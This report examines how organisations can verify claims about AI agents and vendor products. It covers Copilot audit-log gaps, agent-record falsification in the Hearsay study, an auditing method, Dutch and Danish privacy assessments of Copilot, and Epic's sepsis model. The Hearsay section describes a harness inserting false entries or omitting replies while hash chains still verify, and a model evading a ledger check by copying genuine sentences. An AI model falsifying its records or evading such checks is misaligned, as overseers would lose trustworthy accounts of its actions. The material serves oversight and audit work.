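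### Missing entries in Copilot's log

In 2025, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without its audit log showing that it had opened the file. Zack Korman, who works for the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the fault on 4 July and reported it, and describes it in the company's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Korman came across the fault by chance while testing software that depended on the log, so other customers' logs probably had gaps too. A user could also cause the gap deliberately, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read company files without leaving the usual trace.

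When Copilot reads a file for an employee, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction instead of the ordinary entry for an employee opening a file. So when the Copilot entry omitted the file, no other record would have shown that Copilot had read it.

Korman reported the fault the same day. Microsoft later told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August, but it refused to assign a CVE number, which would have put the fault in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it gives CVE numbers to fixes "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and it would install this one itself. It also said it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the rating rule matches Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. According to Korman, Microsoft said on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers.

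Microsoft's reason makes sense for a flaw that stops mattering once it is repaired, but this repair couldn't restore the missing log entries. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 might find no sign in the log that anyone had opened the leaked file, and wrongly clear someone who had.

Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. *AI assistant*, from heise online, also reports that Microsoft knew about it for months. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes no specific case of harm. This is only slightly reassuring, because an investigator would have needed the missing log entries to find such a case.

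*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test, run after the fix, that produced a record listing the files correctly. This is independent evidence that the fix worked, but it comes from only one test in one tenant.

For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. The log didn't show changes to the agent's sign-in requirements, its detailed logging or the colleagues it was shared with, or the publication of a new version. Somebody with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without creating an audit entry. Anonymous conversations don't produce a Copilot interaction record either.

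Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025. Datadog tested again in November and found two missing, and in March 2026 it still found them unreliable. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Any deployer can copy Datadog's method, because it needs no special access. Staff can list twenty things they plan to do with an agent, including a few changes to its settings, then do them and check the log the next day to see whether it recorded each one. They should repeat this every few months, because the Datadog case shows that a gap can return after a fix.

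### Falsified records in the Hearsay study

Vendors may describe their logs as tamper-proof. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such protection proves. It first examined sixteen agent frameworks, the code on which developers build and run agents, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. None had one. Three kept a log that allowed additions but no deletions, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen lacked even that. The paper used language models to classify the frameworks from their source code, and models from two companies gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen.

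A common way to protect a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from some data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

In a hash chain, each log entry has a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody later edits entry 5, its code and every code after it no longer match. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log, record false entries. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated the codes from the false entries. A valid chain therefore shows that nobody has edited the log since the harness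 wrote it, but not that the entries were accurate.

Harnesses also leave things out of their records when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If a reply from the model contains several, the harness rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 records had gaps of this sort but looked complete.

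The study also tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record. The researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, for example by reporting a failed test as passed. They refined the changes until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copies when shown them beside the originals. Language models and people then judged records one at a time. The last row of the table covers a different set of records, which the researchers compared with a ledger kept outside the harness.

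| Who or what checked the records | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with an outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at spotting altered records. Gemini caught more of them, but only by flagging two in five of the clean records as well. Even Claude would be of little use in practice. If 10 of 1,000 records were false, it would flag about 5 of them and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. Newer models may notice more inconsistencies, but no reader could tell from a log that the harness had left out an email if the rest of the log still made sense.

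The ledger worked better because a program separate from the harness wrote it. That program recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, using rules they had fixed before these runs. Anything only in the ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or a changed entry. The comparison also found SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were real gaps, not false alarms. There were no false alarms in the 84 records, which by the rule of three is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, and perhaps higher because the runs repeated the same fourteen tasks.

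The comparison had weaknesses too. A model with access to the rules got 35 false entries past it by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the rules stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but caused a few false alarms in one record format. In another test, the harness put the same false statement in its record and in its messages to the model, so the ledger of messages contained it as well. The ledger of processes still exposed the false statement in all 11 runs that had a failed test to misreport.

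These agents wrote software, for at most seven minutes per task, in an environment the researchers controlled. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an accounting agent's log is wrong or how often a check would catch the error. But the result about hash chains would be the same for invoices, because it follows from how hash chains work.

The remedy is harder to transfer, because a deployer usually can't put a ledger between a vendor's harness and its model. Both run on servers that belong to the vendor or the model developer. Dai and colleagues also got part of the same evidence another way, by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs. Each copy matched the ledger exactly. After a serious incident, a vendor could ask its model developer for such copies, if the developer keeps them. Under Salesforce's zero-retention policy, there should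 be no stored copies for Agentforce.

A deployer can still record some of an agent's effects, such as emails that leave the company and changes to its own database.

### Checking one claim against three records

A deployer has to decide what it may need to prove before it can know which records to keep. Zhao's test, which the Copilot Cowork card largely failed, requires a claim to specify its policy, its scope, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. The parties should settle all four before anyone looks at the evidence, so that nobody can adjust the rule to fit the result.

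The auditor then marks the claim "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable", and for an undecidable claim names the record that would have settled it. This third verdict matters because logs often lack one crucial detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaving out a single field can make a policy impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, an auditor can't check a policy on who may receive a file if the log doesn't include recipients.

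Zhao demonstrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says "a person approves every external email". To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and to version 3 of a policy called P-7.

Under P-7, each email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

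Three systems hold the evidence. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server records the access it grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. All external email passes through the gateway.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server recorded an approved grant at 10:02:11. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same attachment. | Meets the policy |
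| tx-23 | The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation and the gateway recorded a delivery, but the server's complete log contains no grant. | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable |
| An email missing from the agent log | The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. | Undecidable |

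Only tx-23 contradicts the claim for March. Because the log was lost, the firm can't tell whether somebody approved the tx-31 email, so it would be a mistake to call that email a violation. The agent may have sent the unlisted email without the log recording it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. In future, the firm could tell these cases apart by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

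A single email sent without a valid grant refutes the claim that every email an agent sent had one, but no number of emails with grants can support the claim unless the auditor knows there were no others. Suppose the agent's log lists emails A and B, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent C without a grant and the harness left C out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so the auditor would have to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if C existed, so no sound rule can allow that verdict from the agent's log alone. A signature on the log doesn't help, because it covers the entries for A and B and is valid in both cases. If the agent had sent C, the gateway's log would contain it.

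To support a claim, an auditor needs evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, such as a log that neither the agent nor its operators write. Zhao calls this requirement "coverage". Authorisation has to match the details of the action, because permission to send email doesn't show that somebody approved sending a particular file to a newspaper. The auditor also has to check separately that the log is complete, because signatures and hash chains protect only the entries it contains.

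Zhao's proofs depend on assumptions that can fail. One is that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner. In AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow through CVE-2025-12420, for example, even a perfect log of approvals would have shown the impersonated administrator approving every action.

Zhao has not tested the method. The firm and its records are fictional, and nobody ran an agent. A proper test would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict and how long they took. The argument about identical logs doesn't depend on such a test, but nobody knows how much work these checks would be for an ordinary company, or how many would be undecidable because the company hadn't recorded a necessary field.

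### Whether a recorded approval shows real oversight

The confirmation for tx-23 shows that somebody clicked a button in the agent's chat window while signed in to a particular account. A grant would be better evidence of which file and recipient the person had agreed to. Neither shows whether the person opened the attachment or understood why the email was going to the press. In Copilot Cowork, one click on "Don't ask again" can approve many emails.

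Comparing the log with a separately measured error rate can show whether reviewers are paying attention. If the wholesaler's pilot found errors in 6% of the agent's drafts, about 30 in every 500 should contain errors. A reviewer who has approved 500 in a row without a correction has almost certainly let most of those errors through, unless the agent has greatly improved. This check works only if the log records corrections and refusals as well as approvals.

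A manager could check oversight more directly by slipping 20 drafts with wrong prices or recipients into the normal queue, while making sure that none of them can reach a customer. If reviewers stop 15, they are missing about a quarter. With an error rate of 6%, about 1.5% of quotes would then go out wrong, even though every quote had a recorded approval. Twenty drafts give only a rough estimate, but it is better evidence of oversight than thousands of recorded approvals.

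More approvals may make this worse, so Zhao suggests approving a defined batch, such as three named documents for one lawyer. An auditor can still check each email against the batch, and the reviewer has fewer decisions to make.

### Records a deployer can keep itself

An independent record comes from a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls. Many organisations already have three such systems, though each records only part of what an agent does.

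The identity system, which manages accounts and sign-ins, can show when an agent signed in. Microsoft logs sign-ins for Copilot Studio agents that have their own identity in Entra, its identity service. If the agent uses an employee's account instead, the records may not show whether the agent or the employee acted, as with the unlisted email in Zhao's example. Giving each agent a separate account is an inexpensive way to avoid this.

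A mail gateway can record the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash of each message that leaves the company. These records would let the wholesaler answer its first question about the price list within minutes. The gateway won't record messages that the agent sends through another service, or data that leaks through an image link, as in one of the ReLeak attacks.

A database can keep a history of changes, with the account that made each one. Many databases don't record reads unless an administrator turns on read logging, so the history may show that an agent altered a price but not that it looked at one. If the vendor hosts the database, the deployer can export important tables every night and compare each export with the previous night's. That would show what had changed, but not who changed it or any changes that were reversed between exports.

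These records are much more useful when staff compare them with the agent's log. Once a month, staff could match every external email in the gateway's log to an entry in the agent's log, and every sent email in the agent's log to a delivery. If the gateway has 412 messages from the agent's account and the agent's log has 409, three need explaining. Matching by times and addresses is slow, so it helps if both systems record the same identifier for each message.

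When one vendor supplies the agent, the mail service and the identity system, their records are less independent. Comparing them is still worthwhile, because a fault in Copilot's log would probably not affect the mail log. In a dispute with that vendor, though, records from a gateway run by the deployer or another company would be stronger evidence.

Keeping more records also creates privacy and legal risks. The records contain personal data, so Zhao advises storing only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can read them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that logs show Copilot opened.

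Detailed logging can add so little delay that someone waiting for a quote wouldn't notice it, although vendors may object that it would slow their agents down. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Much of an agent's work still happens where the deployer's systems can't record it. The gateway records the email with the price list, but not the text that the harness sent to the model or the model's reply. It can't show whether a vendor filter removed a warning, whether the agent used another agent inside the vendor's service, or which documents it read and didn't use. The vendor could also pass a copy of the wholesaler's data to a subprocessor without going through any system that the wholesaler runs. For all of this, the deployer has only the vendor's log, unless someone with access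 to the vendor's systems can produce a second record.

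## What large customers found when they investigated

A vendor has little reason to explain its internal records to a firm with twenty employees, but it may do so for a government that could buy tens of thousands of licences. Two Dutch organisations with that kind of buying power, SLM and SURF, had the consultancy Privacy Company carry out a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. SLM manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon, and SURF is the IT cooperative of the country's education and research institutions.

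A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) sets out how an organisation plans to use personal data, how this could harm the people concerned, and how to reduce the risk. The GDPR requires the deployer to carry one out when the risk is likely to be high, although the vendor holds many of the facts needed. A DPIA mainly concerns data handling, but it also covers part of an AI product's reliability because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

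### The advice against Copilot in December 2024

SURF's first 213-page report identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. SURF advised its members against using Copilot and offered to withdraw the advice if Microsoft took suitable measures.

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT managers dated 18 December, gave similar advice. It concluded that public bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, mainly because Microsoft wasn't open enough about how it processed personal data. SLM had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested solutions, but received no concrete commitments. Existing pilots could continue if they stayed manageable, for example by avoiding high-risk uses and tasks aimed at processing personal data.

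SLM had also started to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but suspended that work because the method didn't suit general-purpose AI. Assessors can closely examine a system that decides who gets a benefit because it makes one kind of decision, whereas an employee may use Copilot for tasks as different as summarising a meeting and drafting a letter about a colleague.

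The table tracks the four high risks through the negotiations. The middle column comes from a Microsoft executive's letter, which Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft promised to do by 4 April 2025 | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask for the data about their use of Copilot get incomplete and confusing replies | Provide a guide to reading the replies and look at ways to improve the format | Low |
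| Copilot generates wrong or incomplete information about people | Discuss an industry standard and investigate ways for customers to evaluate accuracy themselves | Medium |
| Microsoft doesn't document exactly what data it collects about use | Provide more detailed categories, purposes and typical retention times | Low |
| Microsoft may keep data about use so long that somebody could work out whom it concerns | Keep it for at most 18 months, except for security or legal reasons | Medium |

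### What the investigators learned by testing

Privacy Company used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and intercepted the traffic between its test devices and Microsoft. For the 2025 update it recorded 208 types of telemetry event, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025). Telemetry is data that software sends its maker about how it runs and how people use it.

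Interception gives strong evidence of what leaves a device because it doesn't depend on the vendor's description. Investigators also don't need a right to audit the vendor, since they can intercept the data on their own computers. But Copilot runs mostly on Microsoft's servers, and interception can't show what those servers store, combine or send to the model.

The investigators also asked Copilot about international data transfers. It suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same source for all five. That source was one of ten articles available to it in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. An employee who checked only that each paper had a source might have accepted the list. PPC Land reports that Copilot also invented information about people and papers that didn't exist. These examples show that such errors happen, but we would need a count of the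 questions asked to know how often.

Another test relied on the GDPR, which lets individuals ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Investigators can use Copilot and then request the data about that use. *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a summary by the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the security service for Dutch municipalities, describes the replies as incomplete and incomprehensible. It adds that an organisation needed an expensive licence to retrieve its own staff's data easily.

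### What only Microsoft could answer

Some fields in those replies were empty, and customers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had withheld the data or had none. Microsoft later said that it doesn't collect anything for those fields. This is plausible. Finding the data in intercepted traffic would contradict it, but the data could be absent from the traffic even if Microsoft's servers had created it.

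Retention is even harder to test, because customers can't watch Microsoft delete a record. According to the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the formal limit in 2024 was 180 days after a user stopped being a customer, so Microsoft could keep records about someone who worked for the same municipality for a decade for more than ten years. Microsoft also hadn't made clear whether the data it kept about employees' use included fragments of their prompts.

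Microsoft gave the investigators less information about accuracy. It said Copilot's answers were becoming more reliable but didn't share its measurements, and its later card for Copilot Cowork also omits accuracy measurements.

The investigators also wanted to know about the filters that remove or block some of Copilot's output, which matter for accuracy because an answer can mislead by leaving something out, and the reader may have no sign that anything is missing. Microsoft had meanwhile introduced a "Workplace Harms" filter, meant to stop Copilot from judging employees on the basis of their workplace messages. By September 2025 it had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose. The investigators wanted definitions and severity scales as detailed as those for Microsoft's filter on harmful content, and they wanted customers to be able to adjust both filters or turn them off.

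### What bargaining changed

SLM and SURF got Microsoft to keep data for less time by negotiating, which tests and questions could not have achieved. Their advice against Copilot was probably their strongest means of pressure. Microsoft was fairly explicit about the exchange in its letter, where it described the commitments as a way to enable SLM to "advise positively" on Copilot. It also said it understood that SLM would amend the DPIA to show that the concerns had been addressed.

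Some of Microsoft's promises are much stronger than others. The 18-month limit is specific, and a customer could hold Microsoft to it. On accuracy, Microsoft promised only to discuss, investigate and provide "insights", which it could do without reducing Copilot's errors.

Microsoft reported that it had carried out the measures before the April deadline and that all its commercial customers would benefit (de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*). If so, even a small firm that had never heard of SLM got a shorter retention period without having to do anything. On accuracy, de Ranitz points to Microsoft's new ISO 42001 certification, which has almost no bearing on how often Copilot gets a fact about a person wrong.

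### Two medium risks in 2025 and 2026

Privacy Company examined the changes for SURF and rated two risks as medium and nine as low in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). SURF replaced its advice against using Copilot with a recommendation that institutions use it with restraint and assess each type of use separately.

The lower ratings are conditional. Privacy Company explains that some of Microsoft's measures weren't sufficient or couldn't yet be verified, and that the risks rated low are low only if institutions take the recommended precautions. SURF warned that it might raise the medium risks to high again if Microsoft did too little. A medium rating here partly reflects missing information, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement of moderate harm.

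Some of the planned improvements were confidential, including changes to Copilot's interface that would add "friction" and encourage users to check its answers. SURF's members therefore had to trust their negotiators about measures they couldn't examine. This is still better than trusting the vendor alone, because SURF represents its members' interests and had already shown that it would advise against the product.

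The next reassessment, in May 2026, did not change the advice or the two medium risks. Writing on Microsoft's behalf, Kimmijser (2026) presents this in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. Kuipers (2026), in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, an article in the University of Twente's newspaper, reports that SURF still saw privacy risks despite the improvements. The article links to a SURF notice that describes the risks as still orange, the colour for medium. Microsoft's and SURF's descriptions both fit the same ratings, so it is worth reading the investigators' own text when a vendor announces the result of an assessment.

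Kimmijser also gives Microsoft's response to each remaining risk. Microsoft considers it lawful to keep diagnostic data for 18 months and points out that this data doesn't include customers' own content. The investigators doubted that Microsoft needed to keep data about individual users for so long, even with names replaced by codes, because a large enough collection of small details can identify someone.

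On accuracy, Microsoft argues that Copilot supports users and doesn't decide for them, so users should review what it writes. Reviewing works reasonably well when an employee asks for a summary of a report they have open. It works much less well when the employee asks what a colleague's emails show about a missed deadline, because checking the answer would mean reading the emails, and a filter may have removed something relevant.

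Even an investigation this thorough covers a product only as it was at the time. Copilot's fault with confidential emails came to light in January 2026, four months after SURF's update. The first DPIA recommended, among other precautions, checking the audit logs. It later emerged that these logs sometimes omitted files that Copilot had opened.

### The Danish government's assessment

Denmark's agency for public finance and management, Økonomistyrelsen, assessed the same product together with Statens It, which runs IT for much of the central government. Økonomistyrelsen's 245-page *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) covers three uses: internal casework such as summarising reports, a support chat for staff, and drafting letters and decisions addressed to citizens. It excludes fully automated decisions, profiling, and any service in which citizens talk to Copilot directly.

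The agency concluded that public bodies could use Copilot for these purposes within the GDPR. It identified eleven risks and judged that, with effective measures, the overall risk would be low to medium.

This conclusion is more favourable than the Dutch one, but it doesn't show that the Dutch investigators were wrong, because Microsoft had already made the changes that SLM and SURF negotiated by the time of the first Danish version in December 2025. The assessments also focus on different risks. All four of the original Dutch risks concerned Microsoft's product and practices, while most of the eleven Danish risks concern the public bodies that use Copilot. For example, nobody may be responsible for the risks, staff may use Copilot for unapproved purposes, or caseworkers may accept its drafts so readily that it in effect makes the decisions.

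The methods differ too. About 120 of the Danish pages analyse whether the processing is lawful, and the summary reports no intercepted traffic, access requests or scored test questions. The agency relies on Microsoft's terms and explanations for facts about the service. For example, the assessment leaves out Atea, the reseller through which the Danish state buys its licences, partly because Microsoft says Atea's data is aggregated to a level at which nobody is identifiable.

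The Danish work is therefore weaker evidence about what Copilot does with data, but it may be more useful to an organisation deciding how its staff should use the product. Its list of risks includes Microsoft changing the terms or functions in ways that disadvantage people. The agency plans ongoing audits of Microsoft's processes, which could provide some of the independent evidence the assessment lacks.

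Statens It serves about 42,000 users and manages one shared tenant for all its customers, so those customers will have many of the settings the assessment describes. Økonomistyrelsen still requires each authority to supplement the assessment for its own use of personal data and to consult its own data protection officer.

### Shared investigations of other products

Groups of customers can also get results from smaller vendors. In July 2026, SURF reported fourteen high privacy risks in Profit, the personnel and payroll software of the Dutch company AFAS. The risks mainly concerned diagnostic data, contract terms and the division of legal responsibilities. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reports that AFAS promised to address them before the end of 2026 and that SURF plans to check in early 2027. Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring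 en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* (2026) reports that SLM's work on Google Cloud ended the same July with no high risks remaining.

These investigations resemble the pooled audits that European banks use, except that a purchasing body acts for its members. They examine privacy. Neither SLM nor SURF set out to measure whether an agent completes its tasks or resists prompt injection, and a favourable DPIA does not show that an agent does either.

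### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have been checking the performance of AI built into vendors' software for longer. The American company Epic sells patient-record software with built-in prediction models, including one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the sepsis model, which scored each patient's estimated risk. Epic had published little about the model's accuracy.

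In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what had happened to their hospital's own patients. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

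At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital does before using the model. This is a fair point about the missed cases, because a lower alert level would have caught more of them, though with more false alarms. The lack of tuning doesn't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all possible alert levels. Retraining the model on local data could have raised the AUC, but that is a much bigger job than adjusting a setting.

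The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use, and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It had also made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. An alert that depends on such an order may come after the doctor has recognised the problem. The case shows that one customer's outside test can reveal a large gap between a vendor's figures and local performance, and can contribute to a change that reaches other customers. The test results are historical and don't describe Epic's current products.

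### How many hospitals test locally

Many hospitals use predictive models they haven't tested on their own patients. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their records software supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

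The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports higher figures for 2024, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may count partial testing differently, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of progress. Both rely on hospitals' own accounts of their testing, and a hospital that looked at a few dozen cases could give the same answer as one that repeated the Michigan study.

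Nong and colleagues also found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or developed their own models. Hospitals with less money and expertise would probably benefit most from others' test results.

### Why agents are harder to check than risk scores

The Michigan researchers had one number for each patient and could later check whether that patient had developed sepsis. They could evaluate tens of thousands of past cases with the same rule without interrupting anyone's care. Even then, the result depended partly on how they defined sepsis, which is one of the things Epic later changed.

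To handle one email, an agent may search for a customer, open three files, change a record and draft a reply. It can make a mistake at any of these steps. A risk score is a single number that can be checked against a later diagnosis, but often no later event shows whether an agent acted correctly. Most agents as a whole therefore can't be given a single performance figure such as 0.63.

Some narrow tasks come closer to the hospital's case. When staff correct the furniture wholesaler's draft quotes, their corrections can serve the same purpose as the hospital's diagnoses, but they wouldn't show that the agent had opened a file it didn't need.

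### What a small deployer can reuse

Another organisation's investigation is more useful when the two deployments have more in common. The main findings about Copilot divide roughly as follows.

| Finding | Use to another deployer | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data that the application sends to Microsoft | High, for the same application and licence | Check the date and its own settings |
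| How long Microsoft keeps diagnostic data | High, if the policy covers all customers | Confirm the period in the current terms |
| Settings that reduce data sharing | High, as a checklist | Apply them in its own tenant |
| Errors in answers about people | Useful as a warning | Test its own tasks and documents |
| Files that Copilot can reach | Almost none | Review its own permissions |

The deployer should first check that its product is the one that was assessed. SLM notes that Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several AI systems and that SLM's assessment covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot. SURF's assessment covered the paid education licence. Neither result automatically applies to Copilot Cowork or to an agent that an employee has built in Copilot Studio.

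Few small organisations will read a 200-page DPIA, so a summary helps. Informatiebeveiligingsdienst turned the Dutch findings into a short note for municipalities. The DPIA recommended not using Copilot until Microsoft had taken certain measures. The note limits this advice to work with personal data, since writing a notice about a public event, for example, carries little or no privacy risk. It also lists settings administrators can change, for example to block consumer versions of Copilot or disconnect Copilot from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Disconnecting Bing improves privacy but may worsen Copilot's accuracy problem, because its answers then draw on older information.

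The note also shows that municipalities can't rely entirely on an investigation done in The Hague, because they still have to label their own sensitive documents. Copilot relies on existing permissions and labels, and most municipalities hadn't done this labelling because it takes so much time.

Templates also save work. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a structure based on one from Ireland's data protection authority. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* is for British health and care organisations, and advises them to review each use because the risks vary. A vendor's template can be accurate about functions and settings, but a vendor has less reason to draw attention to what it hasn't disclosed. A deployer that uses Microsoft's template should therefore compare it with the Dutch findings. Even Britain's data protection regulator used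 vendor material, attaching Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot to a draft DPIA for its own pilot of about 30 users (ICO (2024)).

The University of Twente made sensible use of the existing DPIA. In September 2026 it announced a Copilot pilot for 250 employees, and its head of information security cited the DPIA as a reason to go ahead (Kuipers). The university didn't have to intercept Microsoft's traffic again, but no outside investigation could show how its own employees would use Copilot. It hopes to know that by the end of the year (Kuipers).

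A small deployer can also repeat some of the less demanding tests. An employee can request the data held about their own use. In an afternoon, staff could put ten documents in a folder, ask Copilot questions about them and open every source it cites.

A firm with twenty licences can't negotiate as SLM did, and it won't get a letter signed by Microsoft's chief technology officer for the products concerned. Its best chance is to work through a trade association or a shared purchasing body, or to benefit from changes that a vendor makes for everyone. Concessions written into another customer's contract won't apply to it, so it should ask the vendor whether a publicly announced commitment covers its own licence.

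Small deployers can also contribute. SURF asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data or faulty filtering. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error about a person. An institution whose staff get 2,000 answers a month would encounter one about every five months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Fifty such institutions would together encounter about ten a month. If staff noticed and reported even half of them, SURF would have about 60 cases a year to raise with Microsoft.
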